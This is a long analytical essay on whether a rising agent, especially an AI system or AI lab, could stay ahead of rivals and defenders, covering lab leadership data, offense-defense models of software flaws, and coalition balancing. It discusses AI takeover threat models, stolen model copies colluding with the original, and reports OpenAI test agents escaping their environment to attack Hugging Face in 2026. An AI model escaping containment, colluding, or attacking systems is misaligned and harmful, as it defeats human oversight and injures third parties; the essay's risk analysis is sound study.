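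One difficulty in copying advanced weapons is that every part has to be extremely reliable. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. At that rate per flight, an aircraft would more likely than not lose its engine within 700 flights. A stolen drawing may show the shape of a turbine blade but not how to make thousands of them without flaws. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), by the same authors, argues that a country must first build up its industrial and scientific base, then go through a long and expensive process of trial and error.

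Two cases can't establish a general law, and the verdict on China is out of date. China has since built hundreds of J-20s, increasingly with Chinese engines, and in late 2024 it flew two new stealth designs. A rival also doesn't need to match the leader's aircraft if it can shoot them down with missiles. Still, a delay of a decade or more is long enough for a war to be fought before the rival catches up.

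Leading in AI requires some technology that is easy to copy and some that is hard to copy. A training method may fit in a paper or in one engineer's head, and a finished model is a set of files that a thief could copy exactly. The factories that make advanced chips are much harder to copy, like the stealth fighters Gilli and Gilli discuss. A follower may therefore catch up quickly in the quality of its models but slowly in how many copies of them it can run.

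### The lead in AI since 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

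Companies stay ahead for longer than individual models do, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 overtook it, which kept OpenAI in the lead for more than six months in total. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

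Followers further back are months behind. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Between January and late May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

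To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. When it instead required the open model to score higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months therefore probably understates the lag.

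Epoch gives two other reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve the public scores. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the index omits some of them.

The index also doesn't measure each company's computing power. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies, which matters if the contest is over who does more research or writes more software. The scores don't distinguish followers that caught up by copying from those that made the same discoveries independently. A leader could prevent copying by becoming more secretive, but secrecy would not stop independent discovery.

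### Would followers keep up with automated research?

Diffusion is Davidson's main reason for doubting that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century.

He thinks that even if the leader had far better AI, its own companies would spread its technology. AI that can do intellectual work is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. German factories would then produce the new robots, which would build the next generation there.

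To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would shrink its own economy to increase its share of the world economy. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or the United States and its allies might extend their current controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

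In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Suppose a new generation of a product appears every two years and a competitor needs one year to copy it. If AI made the leader's research and production a hundred times faster, a generation would last about a week. A competitor that still needed a year to copy the product would finish about fifty generations behind.

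Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks from automated research. Once AI systems do the work, hardly any humans know the secrets, and a spy can't get hired as one of the researchers. He thinks stopping the AIs from leaking would be much easier than keeping a whole industry of people quiet, and that a project with more advanced AI would be harder to hack.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected they account for little diffusion compared with selling products and publishing results. He also asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when a copier starts with extra clues. If copying also became a hundred times faster, the competitor in the example would need less than four days and be no further behind than before.

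Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the copier has equally good AI. A competitor whose weaker AI made copying only ten times faster would need about five weeks, and would be five generations behind when it finished. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far behind the follower's AI would be when research was moving fastest. Davidson estimated that in a very rapid takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He conceded that German companies using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier might then be too slow to catch up.

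They might not have to use the older AI, however. If several American companies competed to sell the best AI, German firms could rent it and use it to copy American products. Followers would also get another chance to catch up once software stopped improving, if the new factories and robots took many years to build. Kokotajlo expects the factories to multiply too quickly for that.

Firms that own something the leader needs could also slow it down. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any better chip-making machine, and if the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI would overcome this by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers to change sides. Davidson replied that such firms keep vital information offline and in their employees' heads, and that replacing ASML would take months. He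 was more worried that the leader might sabotage the runner-up, because ASML would then have nobody else to deal with.

Kokotajlo had earlier found a serious flaw in his own case for a lasting lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. For example, a project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead of a competitor that gains 100 ideas a year. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the competitor can gain 100 ideas in about five weeks, so the project needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

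If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's research would speed up enough to preserve its lead, measured in time. But if nine-tenths of the leader's ideas came from public research, its competitors could use those ideas too, so they would get most of the same acceleration and the lead would shrink. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid AI progress might be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

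The correction matters less when the leader produces more of its own progress. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Automated research could push a company towards that share if it had the best AI researchers and the most chips to run them on, and stopped publishing what they found. The short tenures at the top that Epoch found come from a period when people still did much of the research and companies sold most of what they built, so they are weak evidence about what would happen under those conditions.

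### When catching up restrains the leader

A rival that catches up restrains the leader only if its aims conflict with the leader's. Two AI companies with equally good systems may compete for customers and still lobby together against a law that would limit them both. Equally capable AI systems might likewise cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another.

A rival that steals the leader's AI model is more likely to end up with a system that shares the original's aims than one that builds its own from scratch, which may have different goals or at least different faults. An intelligence agency that steals the model gets all of its capabilities at once, along with any hidden aims. If the agency then used the stolen copy to guard against the original, the copy might help the original instead.

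## How defenders close weaknesses, and how fast

Computer security has the most detailed record of how defenders close the weaknesses that a rising agent would exploit, because companies publish the dates when they fixed many of the flaws in their software.

### The life of one flaw

On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, announced a flaw that let anyone on the internet run commands on a company's server, and released a corrected version. Attackers were using the flaw within a day or so. On 9 March security staff at Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, told colleagues to install the correction within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on an old website where customers disputed errors in their records, and a scan the following week missed the problem. Intruders began taking data through that site on 13 May. Equifax noticed the intruders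 on 29 July and took the site offline the next day. By then they had copied the details of about 147 million people.

Most flaws that defenders repair go through similar stages.

1. Somebody finds the flaw. If that person is an attacker, the attacker's window opens immediately. Security specialists call a flaw that the developers don't yet know about a "zero-day".
2. A researcher who finds the flaw usually tells the developers privately and gives them time to repair it, often 90 days, before publishing the details.
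3. The developers release a patch, a small change to the software that removes the flaw. This opens the window for other attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.
4. The owner of each machine installs the patch, which closes the window on that machine only.

The adaptation lag is the time between a new capability appearing and an effective response being in place. At Equifax it was 145 days, even though a free patch was available on the first day, because the company didn't know where it was running the vulnerable software. Even a prompt patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside and may have copied passwords or left another way in.

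### When both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders can both benefit from a tool that finds flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides invest more. They concluded that in several kinds of conflict, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They illustrate it with a simplified invasion. A border has ten points where an army might cross, and each defending soldier can stop two attacking soldiers. Suppose each point has room for at most 10,000 soldiers from each side. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can.

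| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 |

When armies are small, the attacker can overwhelm a thinly held point. Once the defender has enough soldiers to hold every point, the attacker can no longer do this. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the 1944 Normandy landings. Allied deception forced the German army to guard many possible landing places, and the Germans could have defended all of them more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces.

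The defender eventually gains only if the number of weak points is limited and fully covering a point is enough to hold it. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If they are right, growth on both sides lets more missiles through, as in the earlier example, and probably favours the attacker indefinitely.

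Software looks more promising for the defender. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and repairing one makes it useless to everybody.

### A model with 100 flaws

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them with equal effort s. Each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−s). An effort of 1 is enough to come across each flaw once on average, though chance will turn up some flaws repeatedly and leave others unfound. The defender instantly repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can therefore use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. On average it holds

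100 × (1 − e^(−s)) × e^(−s)

| Effort by each side | Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that each hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. This assumption doesn't affect the result for a given number of flaws found. If each side finds half of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with 25 that the defender has not found.

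When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's repairs barely affect the attacker. Computer security seems to have been in this state until recently. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of such a stockpile each year. If that was typical, more searching by both sides would at first have helped attackers.

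In the model, an attacker can also gain only so much by improving alone. If the defender's effort stays at 0.7, an attacker that raises its own effort without limit can at most double its holdings, from 25 flaws to 50. If the defender's effort is 3, the same attacker gains almost nothing, because it already holds nearly all of the five flaws the defender missed. So a defender that has searched thoroughly has little to fear from an attacker that gets better at searching.

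But a single flaw may be enough for an attacker. When both sides search with effort 3, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of holding at least one. That chance falls below 10% only when both sides raise their effort to about 7.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the two sides search for flaws independently. If both use the same AI model to search, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools could have this effect and that it might offset the attacker's early gains.

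Another assumption, that the list of flaws is fixed, doesn't hold because programmers add new flaws when they write new code. A capable attacker may also find uses for flaws that were harmless before. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks warns that hackers can use AI agents to combine several minor flaws into a major attack. Organisations tend to repair serious flaws first, so many minor ones stay open. An attacker that learns to combine them adds to the list of flaws it can exploit, and the defender's earlier search no longer covers the whole list.

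### What slow repair does

The least realistic assumption is that the defender repairs flaws as soon as it finds them. Suppose instead that some of the flaws it has found are still open, and that the attacker can use any of those it has found too.

| Effort by each side | Instant repair | 10% of the defender's finds still open | 50% still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
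| 3 | 5 | 14 | 50 |

If the defender leaves half of the weaknesses it finds unrepaired, the attacker's holdings keep rising towards 50 as both sides search harder. In this model, more searching always helps the attacker unless the defender repairs more than half of its finds, in which case enough searching eventually gives the defender the advantage.

Publishing a patch before everyone can install it also helps the attacker by revealing flaws the attacker had not found. If patches revealed every flaw the defender had found but not repaired, the attacker's holdings at effort 0.1 would rise from about 9 to 13 when half of those flaws were still open.

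### Judging adaptation from the rate of attacks

Nobody can count the weaknesses an opponent secretly knows about, so outsiders often have to judge who is adapting faster from the attacks that succeed. The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors tried this with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Roadside bombs accounted for more than 80% of the fatal attacks on coalition troops there, according to Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution*. When the troops jammed the radio signals that set off the bombs, bomb-makers turned to wires and pressure plates.

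Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, used public records of military deaths from 2001 to summer 2010 in Afghanistan and from 2003 to summer 2010 in Iraq. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the gaps between them. They then fitted a progress curve, which factories use to describe how workers get faster with practice:

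T_n = T_1 × n^(−b)

T_1 is the first gap in days, T_n is the nth gap, and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If b is 0.5, for example, the fourth gap is half as long as the first.

To explain the curve, Johnson and colleagues modelled the conflict as a race between the insurgents (the "Red Queen") and the troops (the "Blue King"). They assumed that the insurgents kill at a rate proportional to their lead, and that the lead changes mainly around fatal days, when insurgents learn from success and troops respond to their losses. If the lead grows in proportion to n^b, the gaps between fatal days shrink as n^(−b). The table shows the results for a first gap of 100 days.

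| b | 10th gap (days) | 100th gap (days) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | The troops' adaptation has no effect |
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 | The lead wanders as if by coin tosses |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | The troops cancel each advance |
| −0.5 | 316 | 1,000 | The troops are gaining |

The value for coin tosses comes from a standard result in probability, that the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of tosses. If heads moves the insurgents one step ahead and tails moves them one step back, they will typically be about ten steps from where they began after 100 tosses.

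In the provinces with enough data, b was scattered around 0.5, with a few values above 1. Attacks could speed up in all of these provinces even if the insurgents and the troops were equally good at adapting overall. If the race in each province were a fair coin toss, the troops would come out ahead in about half of them, which would then have few fatal days and drop out of the analysis. Only nine of Iraq's 18 provinces had enough fatal days to include.

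The pattern in Iraq reversed around the time of the 2007 "surge" of American troops. The gaps between fatal days began to lengthen, which corresponds to a negative b. This counts against the explanation that fatal attacks became more frequent because there were more soldiers to attack.

Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first gap had a higher b, so violence there accelerated faster. They used this relationship to predict later fatal days from the first gap alone, and reported surprisingly good agreement over several years. Part of the relationship may be a product of the method. If two provinces both reach a gap of ten days by their 50th fatal attack, but one began with a gap of 100 days and the other with a gap of 30, their values of b must be about 0.59 and 0.28. So if wars tend to settle at a similar pace, the relationship would appear however the two sides adapted.

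*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* offers a rival explanation without adaptation, arguing that an insurgent group's size determines how often it attacks. If a group doubles in size every year and each member stays equally active, the gaps between attacks halve every year, even though nobody gets better at attacking. It also argues that the Red Queen explanation is hard to test because it does not specify how real events change either side's position in the imaginary race. Brian Tivnan, one of Johnson's co-authors, told Live Science that the team stopped short of identifying causes and effects.

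*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the same kind of curve, with the roles reversed, to drone strikes on people who had no air defences. They used vehicles less after 2011, when attacks on vehicles had peaked. Defenders who cannot close a weakness can sometimes avoid exposing it by giving up something useful.

The exponent b is therefore a useful summary of whether attacks are becoming more frequent, but it is weak evidence of why. Similarly, a rise in attacks by AI systems could mean that the systems were getting past defences more easily, or only that people were running more of them.

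### Computer security in 2026

AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability by how long a task would take a human expert. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in two years. By May 2026, the newest models were ahead of that trend.

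Defenders can use the same abilities. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how AI could help defenders strengthen their systems and detect threats. The clearest early success is at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser. According to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model helped Mozilla identify 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox. Mozilla said that Mythos could find every kind of bug a human could, and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla believes it is approaching the stage in the 100-flaw model at which the defender has found nearly everything.

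Mozilla writes Firefox and can send repairs straight to its users, but most organisations, such as hospitals and banks, depend on many other companies' software and must install each patch without disrupting their work. Some in the industry speculate that the number of flaws reported each year could soon rise tenfold, to 480,000. Erik Nost of the consultancy Forrester told Hindustan Times that people assume AI will find flaws faster than anyone can write patches.

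The time defenders have to install patches had already shrunk before these models appeared. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time between a patch's release and the first known use of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon, which also sells security services, reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, and attackers never use most flaws, but the gap between five days and 55 is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

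Attackers can turn quickly to a newly disclosed flaw. In October 2026, security companies disclosed critical flaws in PHP that they had found with the help of AI. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The web security company Cloudflare then saw hacking attempts rise into the millions, The Straits Times reported. It is unclear whether the attackers used AI, and the number of attempts does not measure how many succeeded.

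Other figures come from security companies. CrowdStrike reported that AI-enhanced attacks rose by 89% in 2025. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of attackers needed just over an hour to steal data after breaking in, down from almost five hours in 2024. In September 2026 it described an intruder who used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, and said the same work would have taken several people about two weeks. Because these companies profit from alarm and choose which incidents to publicise, their figures are poor evidence of how common very fast attacks are, though they are good evidence that such attacks are possible.

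The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a similar warning on 22 June 2026. They said that AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reports that they expected hacking abilities like those of the most advanced models to become widely available within the year, and notes that the statement does not cite secret sources. Homeland Security Newswire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* concludes that defenders can no longer wait weeks before installing patches.

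*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, made in September about why attackers can use AI more freely. Attackers know at once whether a break-in has worked, and AI systems do well at tasks with such a clear signal. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, because the absence of a visible attack may mean that the defence worked, that nobody tried, or that an intruder is still hidden. Attackers also lose little when an attack fails, whereas defenders work on systems that people are using, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

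Chismon's worry has a precedent. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. No attacker was involved. The incident gives organisations good reason to test updates before installing them, even though each day of testing gives attackers another day to exploit the unpatched weakness.

The predicted wave of attacks had not arrived by late September. Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is some evidence that defenders were keeping up, though a few months is a short time. Defenders also had a head start because Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their strongest hacking models only to trusted organisations, and that lead will shrink as others build similar models.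 Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, or attackers may not have needed new flaws. When AI models reached real systems during safety tests that summer, they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

Defenders have also begun to exploit weaknesses in the attacking AI. The security company Horizon3 tested 21 models and found that they fell for decoys, such as files of fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. A model that opens a decoy reveals its presence before it reaches anything important. Horizon3 attributes the models' failures to training on public security data, which contains little about real internal networks. The company's chief executive said that good decoys could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but also that a capable attacker might recognise them. Since developers could train models to be more suspicious, decoys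 probably give defenders only a temporary advantage.

Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models. All of them broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. Defenders who fail to patch a flaw therefore have another chance to stop the attack.

### Does spending keep the balance?

Some people expect defenders to keep up with attackers because they will spend more as the danger grows. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubted that AI would shift the balance between attack and defence as much as many people predicted. His evidence included estimates of deaths in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend even though weapons have improved for centuries. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths do not measure that balance. Nuclear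 weapons, for instance, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has helped to prevent their use since 1945.

The economic reasoning behind the claim is stronger than the historical evidence. Suppose a company loses $1 million a year to hackers, and a defence that costs $2 million a year would prevent 90% of its losses. The defence costs more than it saves, so the company doesn't buy it. If better hacking tools would raise its losses to $10 million, the company buys the defence for $2 million and loses another $1 million to hackers. Its total costs triple, whereas a forecast that assumed it would do nothing would have predicted a tenfold rise. The company's response reduces the harm from better hacking tools but doesn't eliminate it.

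The argument also assumes that whoever pays for the defence bears the loss. Equifax's customers suffered from its failure to patch, but they had no say in how much it spent on security. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, describes a similar problem in a model of linked institutions. Each institution in the model spends too little on preventing attacks, because part of the benefit goes to others that an attack would have reached. The shortfall grows with the harm that an attack on one institution does to the rest.

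Nagaraj and Lee also argue that removing a weakness protects defenders for longer than relying on detection. Detection becomes less effective as attackers improve, so defenders must spend more and more to maintain it. Removing a dangerous capability altogether works against attackers of every level. A company that deletes its old customer records, for example, never has to defend them again. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the distinction is useful for judging how long a defense can keep working against a rising agent.

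A more serious objection to the self-balancing claim is that spending more may not make defenders faster. If finding flaws and attacking become a hundred times faster, but a person still needs a month to test and approve each patch, that delay matters far more. Similarly, a fixed lag leaves a follower further behind when capability doubles faster.

The effect shows up when new flaws keep arriving. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, each side searches at a rate of s per year (so that it takes 1/s years on average to find a given flaw), and each repair takes L years. At a typical moment, the attacker can use

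100 × (L + e^(−sL) / 2s)

flaws. The second term shrinks as both sides search faster, but the first does not.

| Average time to find a flaw | Usable flaws with instant repair | Usable flaws with a one-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 54 |
| 5 weeks | 5 | 11 |
| 4 days | 0.5 | 8 |

Faster searching still helps the defender when repair takes a month, because it cuts the attacker's usable flaws from 54 to about 8. But the number cannot fall below about 8, however fast both sides search. If AI helps programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, that minimum rises to about 83.

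A faster attacker can also do more with each flaw while it stays open. In the incident that Palo Alto Networks described, AI cut an attack from about two weeks to ten hours, which would raise the number of attacks an attacker could carry out through one flaw from about two a month to 72. If searching also became a hundred times faster, the attacker's monthly opportunities to attack would fall from about 110 to 36 with instant repair, but rise from about 120 to 600 with a one-month repair. These totals combine invented figures with one company's account of a single incident, so their sizes mean little. The more useful result is that the same improvement in AI helps the defender if repairs are fast enough and hurts it otherwise.

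The fixed-delay objection therefore seems stronger than the self-balancing claim wherever people must approve each repair. But little of that delay is fixed. Web browsers already update themselves within days without an administrator's approval, because a failed update usually does little harm. Computer Weekly reports that the British government plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Chismon says such defence is not yet reliable, and that nobody has worked out how to make it safe enough. He suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

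Being able to undo a step may shorten the delay more than anything else, because an organisation can then act before it is sure the step is necessary. Equifax could have taken its dispute website offline on 9 March 2017 and installed the patch later, though this would have annoyed some customers. A hospital can't take the software that runs its intensive care unit offline while it waits to install a patch.

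## How coalitions and institutions respond

Patching one system leaves an intruder free to try another, so people may also join forces against the intruder. If they join forces because a rising agent's growth alarms them, each gain in its capability also adds to the opposition it faces.

A state that fears a stronger one can build up its own forces or find allies, which political scientists call balancing. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each must look after its own survival. Waltz expected weaker states, when free to choose, to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. He contrasted this with a contest to lead a political party, in which the losers usually rally round the winner, since they lose an office but not their safety. Whether people balance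 against a rising agent or join it therefore depends on what they expect to lose if it wins. For example, governments may see a company as dangerous while its customers see it as a good supplier.

### Followers who restrain their leaders

People also balance within small groups. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) concluded that many small societies have no powerful rulers because their members deliberately maintain equality. They disapprove of bossiness and act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate their leaders. Other scholars had mostly explained equality as an unintended result of ecological or social conditions, but Boehm pointed out that egalitarian behaviour occurs in a wide variety of settings.

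The group usually begins with criticism and ridicule. If that fails, people may ignore the offender's orders, move away, or in extreme cases kill him. Another anthropologist, Richard Lee, recorded how a !Kung community in southern Africa dealt with /Twi, a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died both men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility. Weapons like these make it easier to restrain a strong man, because even a weak opponent can kill him.

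This form of restraint has not worked everywhere. Teaching notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville describe apes as fairly despotic, nomadic foragers as highly egalitarian, and most settled farming societies as despotic again. A likely reason is that a ruler who controls stored grain can use it to reward some of the group for helping him control the others, who can't easily leave their fields. In a foraging band, everybody can also see what a would-be ruler is doing and discuss it the same evening. A rising agent that works out of sight or can reward its supporters would be harder to restrain in this way.

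### When balancing fails

Most of the evidence for balancing between states came from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked for it elsewhere in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, using eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years. The cases range from the Assyrian empire, ancient India and the rise of Rome to the Americas after 1400 and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. For each system, the researchers asked whether states tried to balance against the strongest power and whether they stopped it from dominating the rest. The full studies are in a companion book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

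The researchers found no general tendency towards balance. Since the theory is supposed to hold everywhere, they reasoned that one significant counterexample would refute it, and they counted all eight cases as counterexamples. The cases weren't a random sample, so they can't show how often balancing fails, but it clearly fails too often to rely on.

Free-riding is one reason coalitions fail to stop a rising power. Every rival gains if someone stops it, but each would prefer that the others do the fighting. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last of them, stood aside while the other five fell and then surrendered almost without a fight.

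States can also misjudge which power is the threat and balance against the wrong one. Around 200 BC, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was nearer and looked more dangerous. Rome defeated Macedon and within decades dominated the whole Greek world.

Conquest can also make further conquest easier. In 853 BC, an alliance of about a dozen rulers checked the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. About a century later, Assyria began turning defeated kingdoms into provinces that supplied taxes and soldiers for later campaigns.

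In an invented example, a rising state has 40 units of strength, its five neighbours have 20 each, and the ratio form of the contest function applies with m = 2. The state's first defeat ends its rise.

| What the neighbours do | Chance that the rising state conquers all five |
|---|---|
| Fight together | 14% |
| Fight one at a time, when conquest adds nothing to the victor's strength | 33% |
| Fight one at a time, when the victor gains 80% of each loser's strength | 60% |

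Even here, neighbours are strongly tempted to free-ride. If four are already fighting together, the rising state has a 20% chance of beating them. A fifth can lower that chance by only six percentage points, and may decide this isn't worth a war. If all five reason this way, each fights alone and the chance rises to as much as 60%.

Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that one state is likely to dominate when it can govern what it conquers and no new powers enter the system from outside. European states were lucky that two outside powers, Russia and later the United States, joined their contests. An AI system might be unusually good at governing what it conquers, because it could run copies of itself on any computers it seized and would not need decades to turn a conquered population into loyal taxpayers.

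Failing to balance against a stronger power is not always a mistake. For long periods China's neighbours largely accepted its leading position, and China mostly left them alone. Fear of a stronger power puts real pressure on states, but the results vary. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, by a political scientist who had reviewed four books on the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, but not a weak version that separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about their results. Balancing therefore supports only the modest version of the Red Queen objection.

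### Where an institution loses time

Between a harmful act and an effective response, an institution has to get through five steps.

1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribution: somebody finds out who or what did it.
3. Agreement: the people whose help is needed accept that it happened and that it matters.
4. Decision: they choose what to do.
5. Enforcement: they make the agent, or whoever controls it, comply.

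When each step has to wait for the one before it, the delays add up. An institution that takes 60 days to detect an attack and 10 days to do everything else gains little by making decisions faster. The ancient alliances could see an approaching army and knew whose it was, so most of their delay came from reaching agreement. In two incidents in 2026 involving agents built by OpenAI, most of the early delay came from detecting the incident, attributing it and passing on the news.

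### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and the peak lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and responded to it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

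Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff had trouble analysing the attack because the leading commercial AI models refused to process the attacker's code, so the staff used an open-weight model that they could run themselves. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day.

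The victim had therefore contained the attack before OpenAI, the agents' owner, knew about it. The activity that led to the attack began in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Once OpenAI knew its agents were the attackers, it could act without anyone else's agreement. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) for its latest models intended for release. The company cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra,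 might be a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it had identified its agents as the attackers.

A training pause interrupts the growth that the dominance argument depends on, but OpenAI paused alone and decided for itself when to resume. If AI capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps training gains about 8% on a company that stops for two weeks. One company can accept a loss that small, but a year-long pause would put it behind by a factor of eight. Long pauses therefore face the free-riding problem that defeated many alliances, since each company would prefer that the others stop instead.

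### The Medicare portal

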